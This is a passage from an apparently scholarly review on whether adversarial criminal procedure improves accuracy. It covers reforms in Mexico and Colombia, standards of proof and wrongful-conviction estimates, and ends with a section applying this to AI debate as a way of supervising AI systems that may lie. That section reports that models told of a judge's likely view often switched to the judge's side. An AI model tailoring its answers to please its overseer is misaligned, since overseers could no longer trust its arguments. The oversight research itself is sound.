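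The calculation depends on parallel trends, the assumption that torture in region A would also have fallen by 8 points under the old procedure. If the government had started with the regions whose police were already improving fastest, torture in region A might have fallen by 12 points anyway, and the true effect would be only 3. Researchers can check whether torture rates in the regions moved together in earlier years. They can also rerun the calculation as if the reform had come two years earlier, which should show no effect. Passing these tests makes the assumption more believable but can't prove it.

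Region B also stops being a clean comparison once it switches. The more careful studies therefore use places that have not yet switched to estimate what would have happened without the reform, and no such places remain after the last region switches. The method is best at measuring the reform's effects in the first few years, when police, lawyers and judges are still learning the new rules.

### Torture in Mexico

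Mexico's reform barred confessions made without a defence lawyer present, and introduced judges who must release suspects if the police arrested them unlawfully. Magaloni and Rodriguez used a 2016 government survey of 58,127 prisoners to find out whether torture declined. They counted prisoners as tortured if, in custody, someone had crushed them with a heavy object, given them electric shocks, suffocated them, held them under water, burned them or stabbed them. By this definition, 54 per cent of the prisoners had been tortured, and even more had been beaten.

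Magaloni and Rodriguez could compare places only in states that introduced the new procedure for all crimes at once in a given area. In those states, 56 per cent of prisoners arrested before the switch reported torture, against 38 per cent of those arrested after it. In the staged comparison, the reform accounts for only 4 to 6 percentage points of that drop. Tests using false reform dates two, three and four years too early showed no significant effect.

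Two further results suggest that the new rules made the difference. Torture fell by about 10 points among suspects arrested by the ministerial police, who investigate for the prosecutor and have the most use for a confession, but hardly at all among those arrested by municipal police. The reform also made an exception for organised crime, allowing the authorities to hold a suspect without charge for up to 40 days and then extend this by another 40. Among prisoners accused of gang-related crimes, the reform made almost no difference to torture.

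All of this relies on what prisoners said. Those still awaiting a sentence reported torture more often than those already sentenced, possibly because they hoped it would help their case, but the results held when Magaloni and Rodriguez matched prisoners on whether they had been sentenced. A problem that is harder to fix is that judges may have released people whom the police had tortured. The prison survey would then have missed them, and reported torture would fall even if the police had not changed. Fewer convictions would still rest on forced confessions, but the estimate would exaggerate how much the police had reformed.

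The fall in reported torture under the new procedure is the Latin American finding that bears most clearly on accuracy. A confession is useful evidence only if guilty people are much more likely to make it than innocent ones. Suppose that 40 in 100 guilty suspects and 2 in 100 innocent ones confess without torture, and that 90 and 70 confess under torture. A guilty suspect is then 20 times as likely as an innocent one to confess without torture, but only about 1.3 times as likely under torture. A court that treats both kinds of confession as proof will convict many innocent people. However, more than a third of the prisoners arrested under the new procedure still reported torture, so the improvement was limited.

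### Planted evidence in place of confessions

Magaloni and Salmón repeated the comparison with a 2021 survey of about 60,000 prisoners. They estimate that the reform cut torture by 8.5 percentage points, from 58 per cent. The two studies date the reform differently, which may explain part of the gap between their estimates. In the State of Mexico, for example, the 2020 study dates the switch to 2016, when a new national code arrived, while Magaloni and Salmón date it to between 2009 and 2011, when the state first changed its own procedure.

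Their larger figure, 8.5 points, is less secure. When they tested a false reform date two years before the real one, they found a statistically significant fall of 4 points, although they write that none of the false dates had a significant effect. Some of the 8.5-point fall may therefore reflect a decline that had already begun.

The reform changed what happened in court more than what happened in police stations. It raised the share of prisoners who said a judge had been present at their trial by 33 percentage points, from 41 per cent, and the share who said a defence lawyer had been present by 13 points, from 58 per cent.

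The share of prisoners who said the prosecution had used drugs or weapons as evidence against them rose 3 percentage points, from 17 per cent. Convictions for drug trafficking rose 2 points. (One passage in the paper describes this as a fall, apparently by mistake, since the regression results and the abstract both report a rise.) Convictions for homicide did not change significantly.

A possible innocent explanation for these figures is that police who could no longer rely on confessions searched harder for physical evidence. The survey can't distinguish a gun the police found from one they planted. Magaloni and Salmón think planting explains much of the rise, based on the 18 months one of them spent observing prosecutors in Mexico City between 2019 and 2022.

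In one case, the police brought in a bag of marijuana that still had "police" and a price of $125 written on it, and the prosecutor gave them hand sanitiser to rub off the writing before the forensic photograph. At one agency, the same woman appeared as the victim in several violent robberies, each time under a different name. The weapon was often the same brand of kitchen knife, sold in almost any hardware shop. The officer in charge of one agency said that when judges became more lenient about drug dealing, his staff fabricated more robberies instead. Monthly evaluations rewarded prosecutors for indictments and counted rejected arrests against them.

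This is strong evidence that fabrication was routine in the offices they visited, but weaker evidence that the reform caused it. The observation began after Mexico City had switched, so nobody had watched the same offices under the old procedure. Mexico City also introduced the reform by type of crime, so the statistical comparison excluded it. The best support for a causal link comes from interviews with police. One of the 115 officers Magaloni and Salmón interviewed in Mexico City, Guadalajara and Monterrey explained, "Before, we pressured the person. Now we pressure the paperwork."

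Some prosecutors defended the practice by saying that most of the people they framed were guilty of something else. Even if this is true, the court has wrongly found that a man sold drugs or robbed a woman, and nobody has checked whether he committed another crime.

An adversarial hearing is supposed to catch such errors, but a defendant who knows the knife isn't his can seldom prove it. The false-victim trick works because each defence lawyer and judge normally sees her only once. A well-funded public defender's office that handled many of these cases might recognise her. Prosecutors also still read from their written files at hearings, so the files kept some of their influence, as they did in Italy after 1992.

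### Fewer arrests in Colombia

Colombia's new code also moved the power to issue arrest warrants and approve warrantless arrests from prosecutors to judges. In an early working paper, David Hausman and Dorothy Kronick found that such reforms reduced arrests in Colombia and Venezuela.

Idrobo, Kronick and Slough (2024), in *The Effect of Oversight on the Quantity and Quality of Policing*, used the four stages of Colombia's reform to study its effect on policing. They found that arrests fell by about 40 per cent. Arrests for vandalism fell by 90 per cent and for drugs by 60 per cent, but arrests for homicide did not fall. Convictions per arrest seem to have risen, though Idrobo and colleagues warn that the court data are much poorer than the police data.

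Convictions per arrest can rise because police become more accurate and stop arresting people against whom they have little evidence, or because they stop making arrests that courts don't pursue. In 2004 Colombian police made 17,000 arrests for vandalism, and courts convicted only seven people of it. The police may have caught most of the others in the act, and the courts may have had no interest in their cases. If so, dropping those arrests saved time without preventing any mistakes.

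In *On the Tension Between Due Process Protection and Public Safety*, Acosta, Mejia and Zorro Medina (2026) follow Colombian cases from the first report to the outcome, using the same four stages. Most of their measures are little evidence of whether courts got the facts right.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Possible bearing on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Charged suspects held in jail before trial | 34% fewer for homicide, 18% fewer for property crime | Indirect: a suspect who is free can look for witnesses and has less reason to plead guilty |
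| Length of proceedings | 19% shorter | Slight: memories are fresher, but there is less time to investigate |
| Investigations settled before any charge | 42% more for property crime, 65% more for assault | Unclear: no court tests the facts |
| Share of reported crimes that led to charges | 16–27% lower | Unclear: the dropped suspects may have been guilty or innocent |
| Recorded crime | 29% higher for property crime, 15% higher for violent crime | None directly |

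The fall in jail detention overstates the change for some suspects, because courts confined more of them to their homes. Total detention, in jail and at home, fell by 27.5 per cent for homicide but barely changed for property crime. Idrobo and colleagues note that a 2012 study by Tiede also found less detention before trial in Chile. Less detention could matter because suspects who want to go home have a reason to confess, as the custody of suspects in Japan suggests. But Acosta and colleagues found that the increase in resolved cases came mainly from settlements and guilty pleas, so pleading guilty may still have been the quickest way out of detention.

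Researchers dispute whether the rise in recorded crime reflects more actual crime. Idrobo and colleagues say that Colombia changed how it registered crimes, so police records can't be used to compare crime before and after the reform. They found no effect on homicides using death records, and victim surveys did not show more crime, but neither source is precise enough to rule out an increase. Insurers' records showed slightly more vehicle theft, also with a wide margin of error.

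The same problem affects the share of crimes that led to charges. If the police recorded 29 per cent more property crimes and prosecutors charged as many people as before, that share would fall by 22 per cent, close to the 24 per cent fall that Acosta and colleagues report. Better record-keeping could therefore explain most of the fall for property crime, but only about half of the fall for assault.

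Acosta and colleagues also summarise two studies that link Mexico's reform to more homicides, especially where organised crime was already established. One of them, Cepeda-Francese and Ramírez-Álvarez (2023), used indictments per murder as a measure and found signs that prosecutors had become less able to bring murder cases. If the state can't build cases against guilty people, more killers go free without any court making a false acquittal. A procedure can therefore look accurate in its verdicts while failing to deal with most crimes.

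In an extreme case, Hanson and Kronick's *Official Vigilantism* (2024) finds that some Venezuelan police officers responded to the country's 1999 change in procedure by killing people they could no longer arrest or detain. No court judged those people, so the killings don't appear in any measure of how well courts decide. By contrast, *Policing Police*, PDRI-DevLab's summary of Kronick's work with Hausman, reports that Colombian officers accepted the limits on arrests without turning to other abuses, and that their chiefs had supported the new rules.

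### Which part of the reform mattered

The staged comparisons measure the combined effect of everything that changed on the same day. Chile created a new prosecution service and a public defender's office. Colombia expanded settlements along with oral hearings. Mexico required lawyers at confessions, strict records of how evidence was handled, and a register of arrests, and let some offenders pay compensation instead of going to prison. The Philadelphia and San Francisco studies suggest that public defenders alone can change outcomes substantially. In the staged comparisons, their effect would appear as an effect of adversarial procedure.

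The decline in torture most plausibly came from judicial review of arrests and the ban on confessions made without a lawyer present. Neither requires two parties to question witnesses in court, so a country with judge-led trials could adopt both. The evidence from Mexico therefore supports early control of the police more than having the parties present the evidence at trial. Many cases in these countries now end in a settlement or a guilty plea, so the new trial hearing may have decided relatively few of them.

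The long-term effects of the Mexican reform will be harder to study because Mexico amended its constitution in September 2024 so that voters elect judges, and held the first elections in June 2025. This doesn't affect the two prison studies, whose surveys date from 2016 and 2021. But if a later survey found more torture, or less, the change could be due to either the earlier reform or the elected judges.

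The direction of any effect from electing judges is also uncertain. At a neighbourhood meeting during Magaloni and Salmón's fieldwork, residents complained about a robber, and the police captain said that judges let criminals walk free under the new system. One resident replied that the police themselves caught robbers and released them. But if enough voters believe the captain, a judge who needs their votes may hesitate to release a suspect because the police arrested him unlawfully. Some states elected their local judges in 2025 and others postponed their elections, which could allow another staged comparison. But the states chose their own dates, so researchers would have to check that those that went first were not already following a different trend.

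## How standards and burdens of proof allocate errors

The standard of proof sets how sure a court must be, so two courts that weigh the same evidence equally well can still convict different numbers of people if their standards differ. A common-law criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, while an ordinary civil court only has to find a claim more likely true than not. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence falls short, which in a criminal trial is the prosecution. Neither rule helps a court find out what happened, but together they determine which kind of mistake it makes more often.

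### Where to set the bar

In a 1968 article, the American law professor John Kaplan treated a verdict as a decision under uncertainty. Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, sets out the steps. Let P be the probability that the defendant is guilty, Di the harm of convicting an innocent person and Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty one. A conviction does harm only if the defendant is innocent, so its expected harm is (1 − P) × Di. The expected harm of an acquittal is P × Dg. The court should convict when an acquittal would do more harm:

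P × Dg > (1 − P) × Di

If a false conviction is k times as bad as a false acquittal, Di equals k × Dg, and the condition becomes

P > k / (k + 1)

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many lawyers read this as k = 10, which sets the standard of proof at 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Benjamin Franklin preferred a hundred to one, and according to *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer*, other writers have chosen figures from 1 to 1,000.

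| How many times worse a false conviction is (k) | Convict only if the probability of guilt is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

Scholars usually put the criminal standard between 90 and 99 per cent, according to *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026). That range corresponds to values of k from 9 to 99, so people who agree on the standard may still disagree widely about how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal.

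In civil cases, wrongly holding a defendant liable is often about as bad as wrongly rejecting a claim, which puts the standard of proof at 50 per cent. Ligertwood's example is a road accident in which both sides are insured. The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* add that a criminal court can decline to punish anybody, but somebody always has to pay for a crash. If a civil court rejects a pedestrian's claim for lack of evidence, she has to cover her own losses.

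When the standard of proof is 50 per cent, the burden of proof matters only if the two sides are exactly even, which almost never happens. But Kaplow (2012) suggests in *Burden of Proof* that fact-finders may see many close cases as ties, so a claimant in practice needs perhaps 55 per cent. The burden matters far more when nobody produces evidence, as in the disputes with the driver's camera, where the outcome of every case without evidence depended on which side the arbitrator ruled against by default.

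Kaplan thought that the standard of proof should vary with the crime and even with the defendant. Ligertwood shows that a jury could then convict a man suspected of a series of burglaries on slight evidence. The jury might think that acquitting him would be disastrous, and that convicting him wrongly would do little harm because he has a criminal record, no job and no family. The law doesn't allow this, because jurors may decide only whether the prosecution has proved the facts to a fixed standard. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe was sceptical about using such methods in court, and thought that if anybody used a formula like Kaplan's, it should be lawmakers setting one standard for the whole system. Australian civil courts vary the standard to some extent. In a 1938 divorce case, Justice Dixon said that a judge should be harder to satisfy when the allegation or its consequences are serious.

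### Why a 91 per cent bar doesn't give ten to one

*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains that a 91 per cent standard of proof can lead to any ratio of false acquittals to false convictions, including one with more false convictions than false acquittals. The standard therefore does not guarantee that a court will acquit ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts.

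When a well-calibrated court puts the chance of guilt at 95 per cent, 95 out of 100 such defendants are guilty. Suppose this court tries 100 defendants it considers 95 per cent likely to be guilty, and some others it considers 50 per cent likely to be guilty. It convicts everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

| Defendants at 50% | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | False convictions to false acquittals |
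|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 1 to 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 to 2 |

The court is equally careful in every row. The ratio depends on which cases come to trial and how well the evidence separates guilty people from innocent ones. If Ramseyer and Rasmusen are right that Japanese prosecutors drop doubtful cases, Japan would resemble the bottom row no matter how strict its judges were.

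The ratio of errors is also a poor target. A government could move from the second row to the first by prosecuting 80 more doubtful cases. Courts would then acquit 40 more guilty people and put 40 more innocent people through a trial, while still convicting the same five innocent people. The 1996 article therefore objects to aiming for a particular ratio, not to probability thresholds.

Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio does apply to cases exactly at the threshold for conviction. Of eleven defendants who each have a 10/11 chance of being guilty, ten are guilty on average. Convicting all eleven punishes ten guilty people and one innocent person, and at k = 10 this is exactly as good as acquitting them all. If a court is calibrated and convicts only above 10/11, at most one in eleven of its convictions will be wrong on average.

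### Moving the bar for a biased fact-finder

Both results assume a calibrated court, but much of the evidence on judges and jurors suggests that they aren't calibrated. The judge who counted the pedestrian's statement twice put the chance of guilt at 94 per cent instead of 80. His odds of guilt were 16 to 1, four times the correct odds of 4 to 1.

If a judge always overstates the odds of guilt by a factor of four, and everyone knows it, a higher standard of proof can correct for the bias. With k = 10, a court should convict when the true odds of guilt are better than 10 to 1, so this judge should convict only when his own estimate passes 40 to 1, or 97.6 per cent. More generally, a fact-finder who inflates the odds by a factor b should convict only when his estimated probability of guilt exceeds kb / (kb + 1). His verdicts will then be the same as an unbiased judge's, because a constant bias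 doesn't change which cases look stronger than others.

The remedy fails if only some judges have the bias and nobody knows which. Suppose half the judges double-count evidence in this way. Each group tries 100 strong cases, in which the true chance of guilt is 95 per cent, and 100 weaker ones, in which it is 85 per cent. The double-counters put these chances at 98.7 and 95.8 per cent. In the last column, a false conviction counts as ten times as bad as a false acquittal.

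| | False convictions | False acquittals | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges careful, bar at 91% | 10 | 170 | 270 |
| Half double-count, bar at 91% | 25 | 85 | 335 |
| Half double-count, bar at 97.6% | 5 | 265 | 315 |

Raising the bar saves 20 innocent people from conviction but frees 180 more guilty ones. With k = 10 this is a slight improvement, but no bar can bring the harm down to 270. A careful judge puts a strong case at 95 per cent, and a judge who double-counts puts a weaker one at 95.8, so any bar low enough to convict in the first case also convicts in the second. The same is true if one judge's bias comes and goes, or if the strength of a case depends on which defence lawyer the defendant got. To reduce both kinds of error, a court system has to remove some of the bias, for instance by assigning the trial to a judge who did not order the defendant's detention.

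Kaplow's general principle is that accuracy roughly determines how many errors a legal system makes, and the standard of proof determines how they divide between wrongly holding people liable and wrongly clearing them. In one of his illustrations, the strength of the evidence follows two overlapping bell curves, one for people who did harm and one for people who didn't. A threshold midway between the curves holds about 95 per cent of the first group liable and about 5 per cent of the second. If the threshold is raised until only 1 per cent of the second group is held liable, the share of the first group held liable falls to about 83 per cent. But if a better procedure increased the distance between the curves' centres from 3.3 standard deviations to 4, the court could hold 95 per cent of the first group liable and still only 1 per cent of the second.

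### What jurors take "reasonable doubt" to mean

Judges and jurors can only apply a standard of proof as they understand it. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) cites mock-jury studies and surveys of judges in which people interpreted "reasonable doubt" very differently. If two jurors both think it 85 per cent likely that the driver ran the light, but one needs 75 per cent to convict and the other 95, they will vote differently.

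American judges have not settled the meaning of "reasonable doubt" either. The philosopher Larry Laudan collected their explanations, and Dei Vecchi lists them in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*. They include an abiding conviction of guilt, a doubt one could give a reason for, a doubt that would make a prudent person hesitate, and the view that the phrase explains itself. Courts have rejected each of these at some point.

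In 1985, the psychologists Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave mock jurors definitions of three standards of proof, either in the usual legal wording or as probabilities. Stricter standards led to fewer verdicts for the plaintiff, as they should, only when they were defined as probabilities. This is evidence that the legal wording may have little effect on how much proof jurors require, though mock jurors in a civil dispute have less reason to hesitate than people who might send somebody to prison.

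Courts have been reluctant to state the standard of proof as a number. According to the MIT notes, Kaplan thought that telling jurors to convict above 99.5 per cent would amount to telling them to accept one wrong conviction in 200. Jurors who apply the standard without a number may accept many more wrong convictions than that without being told they are doing so.

Laudan objects to both versions because they measure how sure a juror feels. A juror who becomes certain for a bad reason, such as the defendant's accent, has met the standard. Laudan wants the standard to specify how strongly the evidence must support guilt. Dei Vecchi replies that one can read "beyond reasonable doubt" as a method, in which the fact-finder first assesses the evidence rationally and then decides whether it is good enough to justify convicting. Others can check the first step if the trial is public and the court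 gives reasons. This check works better for a German court than for a jury, which gives no reasons.

### How often death sentences are wrong

Researchers can estimate how often courts convict innocent people by studying American death sentences. Lawyers and judges keep re-examining a case while the prisoner faces execution, so they find a much larger share of wrongful convictions than in other cases. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) studied the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004 in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*. By the end of that period, 117 of them (1.6 per cent) had been exonerated or had begun the proceedings that later exonerated them.

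This understates the errors, because some prisoners had only just arrived on death row and over a third had left it for an ordinary prison term. Once prisoners no longer faced execution, their rate of exoneration fell to about an eighth of its previous level. Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical research, to estimate how many would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed on death row.

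For example, in a hypothetical group of 100 death-row prisoners, courts exonerate 2 in the first ten years and then move 48 to life sentences. In the next ten years, they exonerate 1 of the remaining 50. A simple count gives an exoneration rate of 3 per cent. But in each decade courts exonerate 2 per cent of the prisoners still on death row, so if nobody were moved to a life sentence, the total would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4 per cent.

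With the real data, the estimate reached 4.1 per cent after 21.4 years, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. It changed little under other assumptions. It would be 4.4 per cent if everyone executed was guilty and those moved to prison terms were twice as likely as average to be exonerated, and 3.7 per cent if a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty. Gross and colleagues call 4.1 per cent conservative because some innocent prisoners never prove their innocence. By contrast, Justice Scalia had put the error rate for American convictions at 0.027 per cent by dividing the known exonerations, nearly all in murder and rape cases, by the number of convictions for every kind of felony.

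An error rate of 4.1 per cent doesn't show that jurors ignore the standard of proof, because a well-calibrated jury that convicts only when it is at least 91 per cent certain could be wrong in up to 9 per cent of its convictions. It is equally possible that jurors demand 99 per cent certainty and overrate the evidence. The figure also can't be applied to other crimes, as Gross and colleagues warn. Prosecutors may go ahead with weaker evidence when somebody has died. Jurors who still have doubts after convicting also tend to choose a life sentence, so the error rate may be higher among people convicted of murder but spared the death penalty.

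### Laudan against the criminal standard

There is no similar estimate for false acquittals, because American courts can't retry someone a jury has acquitted. Laudan (2015), in *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent*, tried to produce one for violent crime in the United States in 2008.

| | People | Guilty, on Laudan's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Acquitted at trial | 15,000 | about 11,200 |
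| Freed when prosecutors or judges dropped the charges | 217,000 | about 81,000 |

He rounds the first figure up and gets about 93,000 false acquittals (elsewhere he writes 88,000), compared with some 11,000 false convictions. Because some of those wrongly freed commit more crimes, he concludes that false acquittals do far more harm to innocent people and that the standard of proof needs drastic adjustment. He had already rejected Blackstone's ratio in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008). He thinks the right comparison is between an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted and the risk of becoming a victim of someone falsely acquitted.

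Laudan's figure for trials assumes that 75 per cent of those acquitted were guilty. He bases this partly on verdicts from Scotland, where juries could then choose between "not guilty" and "not proven". In one year, 71 per cent of the people acquitted of homicide there received a "not proven" verdict, which he takes to mean that the jurors thought them probably guilty. He also uses Kalven and Zeisel's survey, in which judges called only 5 per cent of trials clear cases for acquittal. From this he infers that about 85 per cent of acquittals were close cases, and he treats most of those defendants as guilty.

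Dei Vecchi objects that Scottish jurors may have used "not proven" for anything between faint suspicion and near certainty, and kept "not guilty" for people they thought had been shown to be innocent. A later study for the Scottish government partly supports Laudan's reading but also found that jurors were inconsistent about what the verdict meant. Dei Vecchi adds that Laudan does not explain why Scottish homicide trials, or the opinions of American judges half a century earlier, should apply to America in 2008. Spencer's model, by comparison, implies that only about a third of defendants acquitted by juries were guilty.

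Dei Vecchi also finds Laudan inconsistent, because Laudan says that "beyond reasonable doubt" is too vague to set a real standard but also blames it for setting the standard too high. Dei Vecchi allows that Laudan's numbers could be right, but thinks Laudan hasn't shown that they are or traced the errors to the standard of proof.

The larger part of Laudan's estimate supports his conclusion least. He reached the 81,000 by counting cases that prosecutors dropped for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence, such as a shortage of staff, an expired time limit or a deal with a witness. Prosecutors would still have dropped most of those cases under a lower standard of proof. A lower standard might have helped where the evidence was weak, but if courts required a 75 per cent probability of guilt instead of 91, and the extra people convicted averaged 83 per cent, about 17 in every 100 of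 them would be innocent.

The comparison of harms also omits that convicting the wrong person leaves the real offender free. If one person killed the pedestrian and the court convicts another, the conviction does the same damage as a false acquittal and also ruins an innocent person's life. This is a strong reason to put k above 1 whenever a crime has really happened, but it doesn't establish that k is 10.

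### Deterrence and false convictions

Kaplow criticises the whole debate for taking people's behaviour as given. Kaplan's formula deals with whether a defendant already in court did it, while Kaplow asks how the standard affects what people do beforehand. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, because offenders expect courts to hold them liable more often. But it also discourages harmless acts that courts might mistake for harmful ones, which Kaplow calls chilling. For example, a doctor may turn away high-risk patients if a bad outcome could easily look like negligence.

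On this view, the best standard depends on how much harm the acts do, how many people are close to changing their minds, and how easily a court could confuse harmful acts with harmless ones. Courts should require very strong evidence when the harm is small, offenders are hard to deter, and many harmless acts look suspicious. A low standard is better when the harm is extreme and easy to deter, and harmless acts are rarely mistaken for harmful ones. Kaplow is also unpersuaded by the usual argument that criminal courts need a high standard because the stakes are high. High stakes make false acquittals worse too, and if both errors become twice as bad, k stays the same.

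He also shows that a higher standard can increase the number of false convictions. Suppose a country has 1,000 serious crimes a year, 200 innocent people go on trial for them, and courts convict 10 per cent of those people, or 20. The country then raises its standard, and courts convict only 8 per cent of innocent defendants. If crime rises by 30 per cent because offenders have less to fear, 260 innocent people go on trial and about 21 are convicted.

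In the example, crime has to rise by more than a quarter to outweigh the lower conviction rate. Researchers could not agree on whether Colombia's entire reform of its criminal procedure had that much effect. Kaplow describes his analysis as preliminary and conceptual, and says that the evidence needed to set actual standards is not readily available.

### Inner conviction

Continental courts instead describe the standard of proof as the judge's inner conviction that the facts are true, and Kaplow notes that these countries don't clearly separate criminal from civil cases in this respect. Kevin Clermont and Emily Sherwin drew American lawyers' attention to the contrast in a 2002 article, and scholars have since disagreed about how demanding the continental standard is. A French judge who says he is convinced may mean that he is 95 per cent sure, or that one side's claim is clearly better supported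 than the other's.

A high standard of proof in civil cases looks like a mistake if the two errors are equally bad, but *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the higher continental standard may be a compromise between minimising errors and giving people incentives to behave well. The paper also argues that the common-law civil standard may give the best incentives, even though it doesn't minimise errors.

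Kaplow's two bell curves show how a standard of proof that gives drivers more reason to be careful could also produce more errors. With the standard midway between the curves, courts hold 95 per cent of careless drivers and 5 per cent of careful ones liable, so taking care lowers a driver's chance of losing by 90 percentage points. With a higher standard, the figures are 83 and 1 per cent, and taking care lowers that chance by only 82 points. But if only 10 of every 100 drivers in court were careless, the middle standard would produce about 5 errors and the higher one between 2 and 3, because most of the drivers would be careful and the higher standard holds fewer of them liable.

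Differences in the standard of proof complicate comparisons between countries. If a German court rejects a claim that an American court would have accepted, the German judge may have learned less from his questions than the American jury did from the lawyers. Or he may have reached the same view of the evidence but needed to be surer before accepting the claim. Researchers can't tell which from the verdicts alone, so they would also have to ask judges and jurors how likely they thought the claim was.

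## What the legal evidence implies for AI debate before biased judges

People who train AI systems face a problem like a court's, because they have to decide whether an answer is right when the system that gave it may know far more than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to do this. Training rewards whichever of two equally capable systems convinces a human or weaker AI judge that its answer is right, so the systems learn to give answers that win debates. This makes them more truthful only if true answers usually win.

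The central hope is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A debater who falsely claims that a car's brakes were sound has to make the claim consistent with the skid marks, the garage's bill and any other evidence the judge may hear, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. Defenders of cross-examination rely on the same idea.

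Michael and colleagues tested debate with human debaters, most of them from a university debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. One defended the correct answer to a question about the story, the other defended a wrong answer, and both could quote short passages. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates, compared with 74 per cent when they talked to a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with a consultant, which is not a reliable difference.

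### Two differences from a courtroom

Michael and colleagues discuss critics of adversarial trials, including Frank and Frankel, and give two reasons why some of the criticism may not apply to AI. First, a neutral AI magistrate is not available as an alternative, because it would need an incentive to seek the truth, which is what debate is meant to create. Second, two copies of the same model can argue the two sides, so neither side has the better lawyer.

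The point about the magistrate is strong, because the promotions, written reasons and appeals that Langbein could rely on to keep German judges careful only work if somebody can recognise a bad judgment. Supervisors often can't do that when an AI system knows more than they do. The human judge can still take an active part, though. The judges in this experiment questioned the debaters and decided when to stop, which is closer to a German hearing than to an American jury trial. They sometimes stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had decided after one round, before either side could answer the other.

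Using identical models as debaters would also remove differences in skill like those among the public defenders in Las Vegas, but one debater may still have the harder task. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), four language models argued about moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion before an AI judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they already held. This helps debate if the model's own view is usually right, but if both copies share a false belief, the one arguing for the truth will be the weaker advocate.

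### Judges who already have an opinion

The 1972 tavern experiment suggested that having two presenters weakens an expectation the judge already holds. Michael and colleagues could not test this, because their judges knew nothing about the stories. In 91 per cent of debates, the judge started with an estimate between 45 and 55 per cent.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Each judge gave an opinion, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser who argued for a randomly chosen side. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single adviser.

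Debate helped mostly by keeping judges who were already right from switching to a wrong answer. Among those with mainstream views, 8.6 per cent of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with an adviser. The sceptics gained about 7 points from debate, as much as the others did, but they also gained 5 points from the adviser, so for them the advantage of debate over the adviser could be due to chance. The study is a weak test of whether debate offsets bias, because the sceptics' general views had apparently not misled them much about these claims. They started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges (62.0 against 64.2 per cent).

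Prior beliefs had more effect in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for instance, will probably also be wrong about American policy towards them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one statement in a pair. The human experiments produced 507 judgments, and the table shows the main results.

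| Who decided | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, after hearing a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A group, by majority vote after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A group, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All the gains after debate were statistically significant, and the single adviser did not help. But the judges in the first row started below 50 per cent, so merely confusing them into guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom ended up right, and random guessing would produce at least 53 right answers about one time in eleven. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate weakens false beliefs than that it leads people to true ones. Levett and Kovera's opposing experts similarly made jurors doubt both sound and flawed research.

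Most of the improvement in the groups also came from the debate. Carro and colleagues formed these groups afterwards by combining individual judges' answers. Those judges were already right 61.3 per cent of the time on their own, and weighted voting added about 4 points. In a separate condition, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent after the debate and 62.2 per cent after people talked it over.

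All three studies compared debate with a single adviser who argues for one side. This is an easier comparison for debate than the one lawyers argue about, in which one person covers both sides, as a German judge does and as the lone presenter did in the 1972 experiment. None of the studies tested the equivalent, a single AI that sets out the best case for each answer. Such an AI might slant its account, but so might the debaters.

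Debate also can't offset a bias unless a debater argues against it. These experiments assigned one debater to each answer, but in the original proposal the debaters choose their own answers. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 paper, models chose a side after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with them, and they often switched to the judge's side. If both debaters did this, a biased judge would never hear an argument for the other side.

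### Searching for evidence

The most encouraging result in Lind and colleagues' fact-buying experiment was that lawyers with weak cases kept searching. AI debate probably gains less from this, because two copies of a model start with the same knowledge. But shared knowledge may also help the copies expose what the other is hiding. In Block and Parker's experiment, adversarial procedure worked better when the opponent had a clue about what the other side was hiding, and a copy of the same model should usually have one. If neither copy knows a fact, or neither notices that it matters, the judge still won't hear it.

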